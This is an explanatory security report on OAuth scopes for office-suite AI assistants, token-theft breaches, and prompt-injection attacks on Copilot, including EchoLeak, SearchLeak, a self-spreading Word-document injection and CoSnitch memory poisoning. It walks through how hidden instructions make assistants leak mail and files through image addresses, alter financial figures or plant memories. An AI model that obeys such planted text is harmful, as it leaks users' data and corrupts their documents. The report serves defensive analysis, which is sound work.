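In Google's Gmail example, Apps Script might by default give an add-on the scope for full access to the user's mail, which includes deleting messages permanently. An add-on that emails its user a weekly budget summary could therefore end up with permission to read and erase the whole mailbox. According to Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, an application should request the full-access scope only if it needs to delete mail without first moving it to the bin, and narrower scopes cover everything else.

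Google tells developers of published add-ons to list the scopes themselves and replace any broad ones. Developers who rely on Apps Script's scan of their code can add the comment `@OnlyCurrentDoc`. Comments normally have no effect, but this one makes Apps Script limit the scopes for editor files to the open file.

Google's guidance isn't entirely consistent. On one page, it tells developers to control the scopes of published add-ons directly, but also says that Editor add-ons, which extend one editor such as Sheets, can often rely on the scan. The page's sample manifest for a Sheets add-on includes the scope for all the user's spreadsheets, so a developer who copies it will request broad access without having thought about it.

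### One file, chosen files or every file

The narrowest file scope for Sheets, `spreadsheets.currentonly`, gives temporary access to the open spreadsheet. The somewhat broader `drive.file` covers files that the user opens or creates with the application. The developer can show Google's file picker so that the application gets only the files the user selects. According to Google's *Scopes*, this access lasts until the user deauthorises the application. Someone who picks a different workbook every week will have given the application access to 52 by the end of the year, even if they wanted help with each one only once.

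Read-only scopes prevent an extension from changing files but not from copying them. `spreadsheets.readonly`, for example, lets an extension read every spreadsheet the user has, which is all an attacker needs to steal the data. An extension that can edit one workbook poses a much smaller theft risk than one with read-only access to 400.

Among the broader scopes, `spreadsheets` lets an application see, edit, create and delete all of a user's spreadsheets, and `drive` lets it do the same for everything in Drive. The `drive` scope also lets the application share files with other people, so it can disclose a file without contacting any outside server.

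Google states that developers cannot limit Sheets scopes to one sheet within a spreadsheet. An extension that needs the supplier's tab and the budget tab can therefore also read a payroll tab in the same workbook. Developers can protect a range of cells against editing, but this does not hide the cells.

Gmail offers finer choices. Google Workspace add-ons, which can extend Gmail as well as the editors, can request the open message's subject and recipients without its text, or the contents of the open conversation. This access is temporary because it requires a short-lived token, which the add-on receives when the user does something in Gmail. An assistant that drafts replies could do most of its work with this access, but one that searches old mail needs `gmail.readonly`, which covers the whole mailbox.

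### Outside requests, sidebars and other scripts

Scripts need a separate scope, `script.external_request`, to make outside requests. Another, `script.scriptapp`, lets a script create triggers. According to Google's *Class Ui*, custom sidebars and dialog boxes need `script.container.ui`. An assistant that runs in a custom sidebar therefore needs that scope, but a fake sidebar like the one PromptArmor demonstrated would need it too. Removing the assistant's unnecessary permissions does not help against an attack that uses this scope.

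The `drive.scripts` scope lets an application modify the user's Apps Script projects, and Google offers no narrower version. Google warns that these changes can put a script's existing privileges to new uses. For example, an application could change a script that has access to Gmail so that the script sends emails in the user's name.

The scope for outside requests does not limit where they go, but developers can restrict them by listing approved addresses in the manifest. According to Google's *Allowlist URLs*, a script cannot reach an address missing from the list, and developers must include a list when they create a versioned release. If the list contained only the developer's own server, a script could not use Google's fetch service to send data directly to anyone else's. It could still send data by other routes, such as email, so the list might not have stopped PromptArmor's script.

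### Google's review of broad scopes

Google sorts scopes into three classes. Non-sensitive scopes, such as `drive.file`, need only a basic check of the application. Sensitive scopes give access to particular kinds of user data and need further review. Restricted scopes give wide access and are subject to the strictest rules.

Google's *Restricted Scopes* includes full Gmail access, `gmail.readonly`, `drive` and `drive.readonly`. Permission to see only the headers and labels of emails is also restricted, but the scopes for all of a user's spreadsheets are in the "sensitive" category, which gets a lighter review. It is odd, from a finance department's point of view, that an extension that can read and delete every spreadsheet in an account is reviewed less strictly than one that can see only email headers and labels.

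To get a sensitive scope for a public application, a developer must justify it in writing, explain why a narrower one is not enough, and submit a video of the consent screen and the feature in use. Google's *Sensitive scope verification* says the process can take up to 10 days. Google turns down requests for features the developer has not built yet.

Only certain types of application can use restricted scopes. If an application can access restricted data from or through an outside server, Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires an independent security assessment at least every 12 months. This would normally apply to an AI extension that sends such data to a model on its developer's servers. Exceptions include test versions and applications that an organisation builds for its own staff. A company's in-house assistant could therefore have full Gmail access without review by Google,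 although the company's administrator might have to approve it.

Google's review helps limit excessive permission requests, because reviewers can tell a developer to switch to a narrower scope. It is less useful against prompt injection. For sensitive scopes, Google says the aim is to ensure that an application's use of them is not deceptive and fits its stated purpose. An honest developer can demonstrate that in a video, but the video won't show what the model does after reading a stranger's hidden instructions.

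### The consent screen with checkboxes

Google's newer consent screen has a checkbox for each scope. Google introduced it in January 2025, first for scripts that people run from the Apps Script editor. In August, Google (2025) announced that published Editor add-ons would follow. After postponing the start twice, it set it for the second week of December 2025. In November, Google (2025) announced the same change for web apps and Workspace add-ons, and Google (2026) extended it to all Chat apps that use Apps Script from 20 January.

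Google's Apps Script documentation now lists add-ons among the places where the permissions screen works, but doesn't give the date when support began. Labnol's *How to Handle OAuth Permissions in Google Add-ons*, by the developer Amit Agarwal, describes the screen's checkboxes for a Sheets add-on that looks up the temperature, writes it in a cell and emails it to the user.

In Agarwal's example, if a user allows access to the spreadsheet but refuses email, the add-on fails unless the developer has written code to handle the refusal. The developer can show a dialog box asking for the missing permission, but the dialog needs its own scope, which the user may also have refused. Google lets developers skip a feature when its scope is missing. It also provides a function that stops the script until the user has granted every scope. If an extension calls that function at the start, users must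 again grant every scope or go without the extension.

The change does not affect existing grants, so an extension authorised earlier keeps its permissions until the grant expires or the user revokes it. Administrators have no setting for the change. The checkboxes let users refuse a permission the developer requested, but not narrow it. For example, a user can refuse access to all their spreadsheets but cannot limit the access to the current one.

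### What Microsoft add-ins declare

Microsoft's *Requesting permissions for API use in content and task pane add-ins* lists five permission levels for add-ins outside Outlook: restricted, read document, read all document, write document, and read/write document. The restricted level gives almost no access to the document's contents. Write access does not include read access, so an add-in that only inserts a standard table does not need permission to read the rest of the file.

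An assistant that reads a budget and then edits it needs read/write access, the highest level, which gives it all the functions Office offers to add-ins. The levels therefore do little to distinguish a spreadsheet assistant that needs few functions from one that needs many. Their advantage is that even the highest level applies to the document, not everything in the user's file store, so it is closer to Google's current-file scope than to `spreadsheets`.

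According to Microsoft's *Understanding Outlook add-in permissions*, Outlook has its own four permission levels: restricted, read item, read/write item and read/write mailbox, each of which includes the ones before it. An add-in needs an additional permission for shared folders. Users can see what an add-in requests before installing it from Microsoft's marketplace, and administrators can check installed add-ins in the Exchange admin centre.

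All these levels limit which Office functions an add-in can use, but not where its web application sends the text it has read. Office Scripts are more restricted because they receive no user token and can call only a limited set of web services.

### Delegated and application permissions

An extension or connector that needs access to more than the open document usually uses Microsoft Graph, the service that gives applications access to mail, files and other data in Microsoft 365. Each Graph permission's name contains a resource, an operation and sometimes a constraint. For example, `User.Read` lets an application read the signed-in user's profile, while `User.Read.All` lets it read the profiles of everyone in the directory.

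Graph permissions come in two types. With a delegated permission, the application acts for a signed-in user. With an application permission, it acts as itself, so no user's rights limit it. Microsoft's *Permissions overview* gives the example of connector agents that run as background services. They need application permissions and an administrator's consent for the whole organisation.

Permissions with the same name can therefore give very different access. As an application permission, `Group.Read.All` gives access to every group in the organisation, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Understanding How Graph Permissions for Groups Work* (2026) recommends assigning it only when absolutely necessary. Neither version covers everything in a group. The delegated version excludes a group's plans in Planner, Microsoft's task tool, because separate permissions control those, and the application version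 excludes group calendars.

Users can consent to some delegated permissions themselves, while others need an administrator's consent. The organisation's settings also affect which permissions users can grant. ad-cloud-sec's *Securing the Claude Enterprise M365 Connector*, a review on a security blog, warns that if user consent is unrestricted, any employee can authorise an outside application that asks for broad access to Graph.

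From 31 December 2026, Microsoft will require a new permission, with administrator consent, before an application can change the subject, body or recipients of an email that is not a draft. The ordinary permission to edit mail will no longer let applications rewrite sent or received messages.

Some applications have permissions they never use. Microsoft's *Secure least privileged access* describes one that lists a user's files but also has permission to read their calendar. In a conventional application, the spare permission does nothing unless someone changes the code or steals the token. It is more dangerous in an assistant that can write its own scripts, because a hidden instruction may be enough to make the assistant use it.

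### How one line adds other people's mailboxes

A single permission can considerably widen an extension's access. When ad-cloud-sec reviewed the Claude connector for Microsoft 365 in early 2026, all its permissions were delegated and read-only. `Mail.Read` covered the user's own mail, but `Mail.Read.Shared` extended this to every shared or delegated mailbox the user could open.

For many employees, the shared-mailbox permission makes little difference. But an executive's assistant may have access to several senior managers' inboxes, and a member of the legal team may share a mailbox full of confidential advice. ad-cloud-sec notes that an administrator can revoke this permission without affecting the connector's other mail functions.

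Other parts of the connector were harder to narrow. Microsoft's `Sites.Selected` permission limits an application to chosen sites in SharePoint, its system for shared documents. Administrators could not use it with the connector, which did not support it because its search covered everything in the organisation that the user could open.

The table gives the main broad permissions from both companies, with narrower ones that would be enough for some tasks.

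| Permission | What it allows | Narrower choice |
|---|---|---|
| Google: full Gmail access | Reading, sending and permanently deleting all mail | `gmail.send` if the application only sends mail |
| Google: `gmail.readonly` | Reading every message | The scope for the open conversation, in a Gmail add-on |
| Google: `drive` | Seeing, editing, sharing and deleting everything in Drive | `drive.file`, for files the user opens or creates with the application |
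| Google: `spreadsheets` | Seeing, editing, creating and deleting all spreadsheets | `spreadsheets.currentonly`, for the open one |
| Google: `spreadsheets.readonly` | Seeing all spreadsheets | `drive.file` or `spreadsheets.currentonly`, though both also allow editing |
| Office add-in: read/write document | All the functions Office offers to add-ins | Read document, if the assistant only answers questions |
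| Outlook add-in: read/write mailbox | The highest of Outlook's four levels | Read item, if the assistant only summarises the message |
| Microsoft Graph: `Mail.Read.Shared` | Reading shared and delegated mailboxes the user can open | `Mail.Read`, for the user's own mail |
| Microsoft Graph: `User.Read.All` | Reading everyone's profile | `User.Read`, for the signed-in user's profile |

### The same grant for an employee and an administrator

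With delegated access, an application can reach something only if the user may open it and the application has permission to use it. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* calls this overlap the effective permission.

Microsoft's example is an application with permission to update every user's profile. Suppose a company has 5,000 profiles and an ordinary employee may change only their own. With the same permission, the application can update one profile when that employee uses it and all 5,000 when an administrator with the right to manage them uses it. If the application had permission to read only the signed-in user's profile, it could read just one profile even when the administrator used it.

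Under the same rule, a connector with delegated permission to read all files could open the finance employee's 400 spreadsheets but not the rest of the company's. This limit offers real protection, but it is weaker for long-serving employees, because an assistant that searches everything can find files they did not know they could open.

ad-cloud-sec's *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector* argues that the effect is strongest for administrators. It says that someone with a SharePoint or global administrator role could use the connector to search documents across nearly the whole organisation, including other people's personal file stores. Email is different, because an administrator's role does not by itself give access to the contents of other people's mailboxes. The SharePoint claim is ad-cloud-sec's reading of how Microsoft applies these roles, and the post concedes that such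 administrators are not members of every site by default. It is less certain than the general rule.

ad-cloud-sec reported this to Anthropic in April 2026. By its account, Anthropic replied that such administrators already have access to other users' data, so the connector was working as Microsoft's permissions intend. That is a fair description of delegated access. But ad-cloud-sec has a good answer, which is that an administrator previously had to go to some trouble to read a colleague's files, and now might only have to ask a question. For an assistant that hidden text can mislead, the administrator does not even have to ask for those files.

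### What scopes cannot express

A scope specifies data and actions, but not a purpose. An extension needs the same permission to read a spreadsheet whether it is adding up a column or stealing the data. Google's policies require developers to use data only in the ways they have told users about, and its reviewers check the stated purpose before approving sensitive scopes. But Google does not check the purpose again each time an extension opens a file.

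A scope also doesn't record whether an instruction came from the user or from a document such as a supplier's price list. Gmail comes closest to solving this with a scope that lets an extension read the open message only after the user does something, such as choosing a menu item. But that action doesn't show that the user wanted everything the model did next.

Permissions usually don't specify where data can be sent, either. Google lets a script's manifest limit outside requests to a list of approved addresses, but this list is separate from the scopes that users see on the consent screen. Google recommends `gmail.send` as a narrower choice because it does not allow an application to read mail, but the scope has no equivalent limit on recipients, so an extension can write to anyone. If the extension also had permission to read the open budget, it could email the figures to a stranger, even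 though each permission looks modest by itself.

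## How does a broad grant turn into a compromised account?

People use "account compromise" to mean three different things. An attacker may read data through a permission the user gave an application, act in the user's name through that permission, or steal a password or token that works without the application. One attack can involve all three, but each causes different harm and requires the user to do something different to stop it.

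### Reading, acting and stealing credentials

An attacker with read-only access through a grant can copy anything its scopes cover. For the finance employee in the earlier example, that could be 400 spreadsheets. Revoking the grant stops further copying, but the attacker keeps the copies already made.

With broader scopes, an attacker can also send mail, change figures or share files. Colleagues have little reason to doubt a message that comes from the employee's real address. Revoking the grant stops new actions, but the effects of earlier ones can remain. For instance, if the attacker has shared a folder with an outside address, whoever uses that address can open it until someone removes the share.

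An attacker with a stolen password can sign in as the user and act without any scope limits, though multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, may block the sign-in. A stolen token allows only what its scopes permit, but it usually works without the password or the second proof because the user has already signed in and approved the access. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) warns that attackers with this kind of access can read and send a victim's mail without the password.

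| What the attacker has | What it allows | Closing the session | Revoking the grant | Changing the password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence over an assistant, through hidden instructions | Reading and acting within the assistant's permissions | Stops the model, but not always a script it has started | Stops further access | Often no effect |
| A stolen token | Reading and acting within the token's scopes, from anywhere | Usually no effect | Stops further access | Depends on the provider and the scopes |
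| A stolen password | Signing in as the user | No effect | No effect | Stops new sign-ins |

Read access can also lead to stolen credentials, because people keep passwords in spreadsheets and emails. None of the remedies in the table cancels a database password that an attacker has found in a file, so someone has to change it in the database itself.

### How long a stolen token works

Google's access tokens usually last about an hour, but the refresh tokens that renew them last much longer. *Why has my Gmail account stopped or invalid?*, a help page from Nylas, which connects applications to email accounts, lists the events that end a refresh token, including the user revoking access and six months without use. The six-month limit gives little protection against a thief who keeps using the token.

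Microsoft's *Refresh tokens* gives the tokens' default life as 90 days for most applications and 24 hours for some that run entirely in a browser. Each use produces a new refresh token, so an application in regular use can keep its access for longer than 90 days. Microsoft does not cancel the old token when it issues a new one, and tells developers to delete the old one securely. A thief's copy could therefore keep working while the real application runs normally.

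The FBI says that changing the password does not end this kind of access. That is good general advice, but Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* describes an exception. A new password cancels tokens that give access to mail, unless they belong to applications built on Apps Script. Sheets add-ons run on Apps Script, so users cannot rely on a new password to shut out an add-on they suspect, even if it can read their mail.

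At Microsoft, whether a password change cancels an application's tokens depends on the type of application and on who changes the password. When users change their own passwords, tokens held by "confidential clients" keep working. These are applications that can store their own credentials securely, typically because they run on a server. An administrator's reset cancels those tokens if it is made in the Microsoft 365 or Entra admin centre, but not in the Azure portal. Signing out doesn't cancel them, but revoking the user's refresh tokens cancels them all.

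### The Context.ai and Vercel breach

In June 2025 Context.ai launched the AI Office Suite, a workspace in which AI agents helped people build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications through another company's service. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), at least one employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer.

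In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in the Amazon cloud environment where it ran the suite. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the suite down. It learned only in April, from Vercel and its own further investigation, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens.

Closing the servers was sensible, but it could not by itself cancel tokens the intruder had already copied. Google can keep accepting a token after the product that first received it has shut down.

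The attacker appears to have used one of those tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel (2026) reported that the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved through Vercel's internal systems and read some customers' environment variables.

Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and keys for other services. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading its value later. The attacker read variables that customers had not marked. According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), the sensitive setting was off by default, so many customers may never have thought about it.

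One employee's grant to an office tool therefore exposed the passwords and keys of companies with no connection to it. Vercel told customers to replace any that the attacker might have read. It warned that deleting a project or an account would not be enough, because the stolen credentials might still give access to other systems.

This was token theft, not prompt injection. Neither company describes hidden text or a misled model. The product's agents needed broad permissions, which helps explain why the token was so powerful, but the same theft could have happened to an ordinary calendar application with the same grant.

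### What remains disputed or undisclosed

The two companies emphasise different causes. Vercel says the incident began with the compromise of Context.ai's application, which may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations. Context.ai points to the employee's "Allow All" grant and adds that Vercel's settings appear to have permitted it. Both accounts can be true, because the attack required a stolen token and a narrower grant would have made that token less useful.

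Neither statement lists the scopes behind "Allow All" or explains how a token with a fixed set of scopes led to control of a whole Workspace account and then a Vercel account. Trend Micro mentions several possible routes into Vercel's systems, including shared sign-in and passwords found in mail or files, but none has been publicly confirmed. It is therefore hard to tell which permission allowed the most damage.

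The start of the intrusion is better documented, though not by Context.ai's statement. Drawing on reports by the security company Hudson Rock and the news site CyberScoop, Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware on a Context.ai employee's computer in about February 2026. Trend Micro first dated the compromise to June 2024, but corrected this on 21 April.

Both companies made the breach public on 19 April. One Vercel customer said that OpenAI had warned them about a leaked key on 10 April, and that the key existed only in Vercel. If that is right, someone had exposed a stolen key at least nine days before customers heard of the breach. This is a single report, and it does not show that Vercel knew.

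Vercel also has not disclosed how many customers were affected. It first spoke of a "limited subset" and later found a small number of additional accounts. It also found some compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to the incident. Vercel and its partners, including GitHub and Microsoft, confirmed that nobody had tampered with Vercel's published software packages. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

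Someone claiming to belong to the criminal group ShinyHunters offered to sell what they said was Vercel's data, including source code and about 580 employee records. Known members of the group denied involvement, and Trend Micro treats the claim as unverified.

### The precedents of 2017 and 2025

Attackers misused OAuth grants well before office suites had AI assistants. In May 2017, Gmail users received what looked like an invitation from a contact to open a Google Doc. Its link led to an attacker's application, which asked for access to the user's account. If the user agreed, the application sent the same message to the user's contacts.

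Users gave the attacker access directly, so the attacker did not have to break into a supplier. Google's *Protecting you against phishing* (2017) says the company ended the campaign within an hour and revoked the attacker's access. The campaign affected fewer than 0.1% of users, which Threatpost put at up to one million people. Google found that the attacker had used contact information but no other data. The quick response probably helped as much as any limit on the grant, since the campaign reached so many accounts within an hour.

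The method still works. The FBI reports that since late 2025 attackers have used it against prominent people and their relatives and acquaintances, often by posing as officials or journalists who want to share a file.

The 2025 thefts from users of Salesloft Drift are closer to the Context.ai case. Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites and connect to their sales records. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that linked Drift to other services.

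Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves used them from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from companies' accounts with Salesforce, which stores customer and sales records. The thieves then searched the data for passwords and keys to other services. Larsen told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations might be affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

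Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, which stopped further use of them. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, according to Krebs on Security (2025), did not indicate that anyone had stolen tokens. A customer who read it could have reconnected Drift without realising that the passwords in its sales records also needed changing.

The thieves also read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues stress that only accounts specifically connected to Drift were at risk, not others in the same organisation. If an administrator had granted access for the whole staff, far more mailboxes could have been exposed.

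### Borrowing the assistant's authority or taking it away

Prompt injection lets an attacker use the assistant's permissions while the assistant is running. The script in PromptArmor's demonstration used the extension's permissions this way, but PromptArmor does not report that the script took a token for later use.

A thief with a token can bypass the assistant and send requests directly to Google or Microsoft from their own computer, at any time until the token stops working. The attack doesn't require a model to misread anything, and no approval step appears because the thief never uses the software that would show it.

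The routes also need different defences. The hidden-text attack in PromptArmor's spreadsheet would have worked even if OpenAI's servers were perfectly secure, and the Context.ai breach did not depend on whether a model could resist hidden instructions.

In both cases, the breadth of the grant largely determines the damage. Suppose the finance employee's budget assistant has permission to use only the open workbook. An attacker who misleads the model or steals the token can then reach only that workbook. If the grant covers all 400 spreadsheets, a misled assistant may copy many of them before it stops. A thief with the token has time to copy them all, and can return next month to copy any new ones.

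However, narrow scopes do not firmly limit the harm, because even one open workbook may contain the password to a payment system. The attackers in the Drift and Vercel cases got data that contained keys to other services, and limits on the original grant do not restrict how someone uses those keys.

### Keeping tokens out of the model's context

A model's context is the text it receives, including the user's request and whatever the assistant has read. If a token for the user's account were in that text, an attacker could use hidden instructions to get the model to reveal it, and would then have access that lasted beyond the injection.

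OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026) describes how the company keeps access tokens out of the model's context for apps connected to ChatGPT. When the model requests a mailbox search, for example, separate software attaches the token and sends the request to the mail service. The model receives only the result, so hidden instructions cannot extract the token from its context.

This is a good defence against that form of theft, but it does not prevent an attacker from using the assistant's permissions. The model can still trigger a mailbox search, and the software will still attach a valid token, so the user's mail could leak even if the token stays secret.

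Keeping tokens out of the model's context also doesn't protect against a break-in at the supplier, which has to store the tokens because its software needs them. The intruder at Context.ai got tokens by breaking into the company's systems.

OpenAI also encrypts stored refresh tokens and uses them to get short-lived access tokens only as needed. It keeps an access token in memory during a request and discards it almost immediately afterwards, so someone who briefly saw that memory would get little of lasting value. The refresh tokens are more useful to an attacker, and their safety depends on how well OpenAI protects the storage and the encryption keys.

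The white paper describes even more valuable credentials. For some apps, an administrator authorises access once with privileged credentials so that ChatGPT can index files from across the organisation. ChatGPT still shows each user only what that user is entitled to see, but OpenAI's software performs this check, and a thief who took the administrator's credentials could bypass it. Administrators can limit which data the app indexes, but this restricts a thief only if the credentials themselves have the same limit.

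OpenAI's "parameter constraints" let an administrator restrict what the model can enter when it uses a tool. For instance, an administrator could allow email only to addresses within the company, which would block a misled model from mailing the budget to a stranger. But someone who stole the access token and used it directly with the mail service would face only the limits that the mail service enforces.

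### Has an injection ever led to a full takeover?

Researchers have shown that broad access can lead to a compromised account, at least in AI browsers, which are web browsers with an assistant that can act on pages. In March 2026 the security company Zenity disclosed flaws in Perplexity's Comet browser. In one demonstration, Zenity used hidden instructions to exploit the assistant's access to a password manager, which could let an attacker steal individual passwords or take over the whole password-manager account. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, multi-factor authentication would have prevented the full takeover but not the theft of individual entries.

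*Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams* (Tom's Hardware) describes an earlier demonstration by Brave, which makes a rival browser. Brave hid instructions in a Reddit post. If a user asked Comet to summarize the page, the attacker could take over that user's Perplexity account.

No publicly reported injection through an office-suite extension appears to have ended in the full takeover of a real user's account. PromptArmor's demonstration of a fake login window came close, but it required the user to type in a password. A full takeover could have gone unreported, particularly since a victim might notice the stolen account but never connect it with a line of white text in a spreadsheet.

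In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to use the technique against AI agents. So far, though, token theft has the longer record of real victims, and it is becoming easier. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) describes a subscription service, first seen in April, that helps less skilled criminals capture tokens for Microsoft 365 accounts.

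## Would narrower permissions have stopped the attacks on built-in assistants?

Someone who installs a Google Sheets add-on at least sees a list of scopes. Microsoft 365 Copilot doesn't show a consent screen for each mailbox, site or folder it searches, so users have fewer chances to refuse access, and an attacker who manipulates Copilot may be able to steal more data.

Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers published four attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot and one on Microsoft's consumer assistant. Narrower read access would have made most of the thefts smaller without preventing them. Blocking every route for sending data out would have prevented the thefts, but Microsoft had already tried to block several of the routes the researchers used. Neither limit would have helped against an attack that changed documents and sent nothing out.

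### Access that follows the user

When a user asks Copilot a question, it searches for relevant material through Microsoft Graph. The search can cover the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files and Teams chat history, as well as internal SharePoint sites (Ravia, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, 2025).

Copilot can open only what its user can open, so a company's sharing settings also determine what Copilot can read for each employee. If a manager shared a folder with the whole company to save time, Copilot can search that folder for everyone.

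A file is over-shared when more people can open it than need it. Copilot makes such files easier to find, for a curious colleague and for an attacker who can influence its searches. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists earnings reports, salary information and acquisition plans among the files an attacker might obtain this way.

Over-sharing also gives the attacker more people to target. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees keeps a salary spreadsheet in a folder that everyone can open. An attacker who wants the spreadsheet could try to mislead Copilot through any employee. If only six people in payroll can open it, the attacker has to reach one of those six. An attack could still go through them, because they need the file for their work.

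### EchoLeak needed one email

Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, built the EchoLeak attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The attacker only had to send an email, from any address, and the recipient did not have to open it. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own material and followed the email's instructions.

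Copilot's answer then included an image from an outside server, with confidential information in the image's address. The user's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information out without the user clicking anything. Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses, but the approved list included one of its own Teams services, which would fetch content from other addresses. The request reached the attacker through that service.

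According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from Microsoft Graph. The user's access rights limited what Copilot could fetch. The attack would expose less than everything the user could open, because a question about one project would normally bring in only files about that project.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) recount in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. Aim knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack.

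Ravia argues that EchoLeak violated the principle of least privilege even though Copilot read only what its user could read. Copilot was a confused deputy because it used its access to the company's files on the instructions of an outsider who had no right to them. On this view, Copilot needed a limit on what an outsider's text could make it do, and narrowing the user's own access would not have addressed the problem.

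Reddy and Gujral propose a limit of that kind. They argue that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. Copilot would include outside material only when the user explicitly asked for it. But it might then overlook something useful, such as a supplier's message that a price in the budget has changed.

They also list the defences they expect to stop each step of the attack. They expect strict limits on outside addresses to stop the last step, the theft itself. Their table marks the separation of inside and outside material as failing at that step, although their text says it would defeat the attack. They ran no experiments, so these are reasoned expectations, and the disagreement between text and table is a reason not to rely on them too heavily.

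### SearchLeak needed one click

In June 2026 the data-security company Varonis published an attack in which the attacker supplied a link to a real Microsoft page. When the user clicked it, Copilot's enterprise search opened and carried out a request contained in the link as if the user had typed it. Keeping outside mail away from Copilot would not have helped, because the attack did not require Copilot to read an email or document written by a stranger.

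Copilot could search the user's mail, calendar, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. In the demonstration, it found an email and put its title, which contained a security code, into an image address. Microsoft had a safeguard that made such content harmless, but it took effect only after Copilot had finished its answer, and by then the browser had already requested the image. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was on the approved list and passed the request to the attacker's server.

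Even one email title can matter, because services often send login codes and password-reset links by email, and Taler warns that an attacker could use these to take over other accounts. Better file-sharing settings would not have protected those emails, because people need access to their own mailboxes, and an assistant that helps with mail needs it too.

Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in early June, before Varonis published on 15 June. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical under its own system. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) says Microsoft also gave it a score of 6.5, which counts as medium, partly because the user had to click. Requiring a click makes an attack less certain, but it was a weak safeguard here because the link led to a genuine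 microsoft.com address, which even a careful user might have trusted.

### A Word document that copied its instructions

Håkon Måløy's July 2026 post *Context Collapse, Part 3*, on his blog En Klype Salt, describes an attack that did not need a way to send data out of the company. The attacker supplies a document with hidden instructions and waits for someone to use it as source material in Copilot for Word.

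Måløy gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website, unaware that an attacker has compromised the site. When the employee uses the analysis as a source for a financial report, Copilot alters internal figures in the report and copies the instructions hidden in the analysis into it. The employee then shares the report, which looks legitimate. When a colleague uses it as a source for another report, Copilot alters that one too and passes the instructions on. The attack can continue even if someone deletes the original analysis.

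Researchers had already shown with Morris II that instructions could spread between AI email assistants. Måløy believes this attack is among the first public demonstrations of instructions spreading through ordinary documents in a widely used office suite.

Least privilege would not have helped in this case because Copilot used only permissions that the task required. It had to read the analysis and the company's figures and write the report. It didn't need permission to send the report, because employees did that themselves. The attack would still have worked if an administrator had removed Copilot's access to every other file in the company.

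Removing write access would have stopped the attack, but then Copilot could not have drafted the report. A milder limit would let Copilot only suggest changes to an existing document, so its author could see which figures would change. This would help much less with a new draft, which has no earlier version to compare it with.

Microsoft struggled to fix the problem. Måløy reported it on 6 March, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. A new editing feature, released on 3 April, stopped the original instructions from working, but on 9 April Måløy revived the attack with different instructions that manipulated financial figures. On 14 July Microsoft tried a second measure, upgrading the underlying model to GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6.

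Måløy published on 28 July, 144 days after the first report and while the attack still worked, arguing that organisations could not protect themselves from a risk they had never heard of. Måløy described the type of attack but withheld the wording of the instructions. Microsoft had no robust fix at that point, and customers could only reduce their exposure by treating outside documents as untrusted and checking the source material and Copilot's output.

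### CoSnitch and the accounts users had connected

In August 2026 Varonis published *CoSnitch*, which describes another attack that started with a link. The attack was on Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant, so it is not evidence about Microsoft 365 Copilot. It is a useful comparison because Copilot Personal users can narrow the assistant's access themselves by choosing which outside accounts to connect.

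When the user clicked the attacker's link, Copilot immediately carried out a request in the link. It could read connected accounts such as Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneDrive, as well as its own chat history and saved memories. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password. Copilot can fetch web pages to summarise them, and the attack used this ability to send the data to an outside server.

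Varonis stresses that neither Gmail nor OAuth was at fault, since the user had authorised Copilot to read the mail. It recommends connecting fewer services. Someone who had connected only a calendar could have lost meeting details but not the contents of their Gmail account. The user's own choice of permissions could have made more difference here than in any of the other cases. Connecting fewer services still would not have protected the chat history or the memories, which Copilot held without any connector.

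A separate flaw let attackers write to Copilot's memory. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page with hidden instructions, Copilot could save the attacker's text, which would influence later conversations until the user deleted it. Changing a password or signing out would not remove it. An attacker could use this to make Copilot describe a known security flaw as harmless, for instance. Least privilege does apply here, because Copilot doesn't need to write to memory to summarise a page. A rule that only the user's own requests could add memories would have blocked the hidden instruction without affecting the summary.

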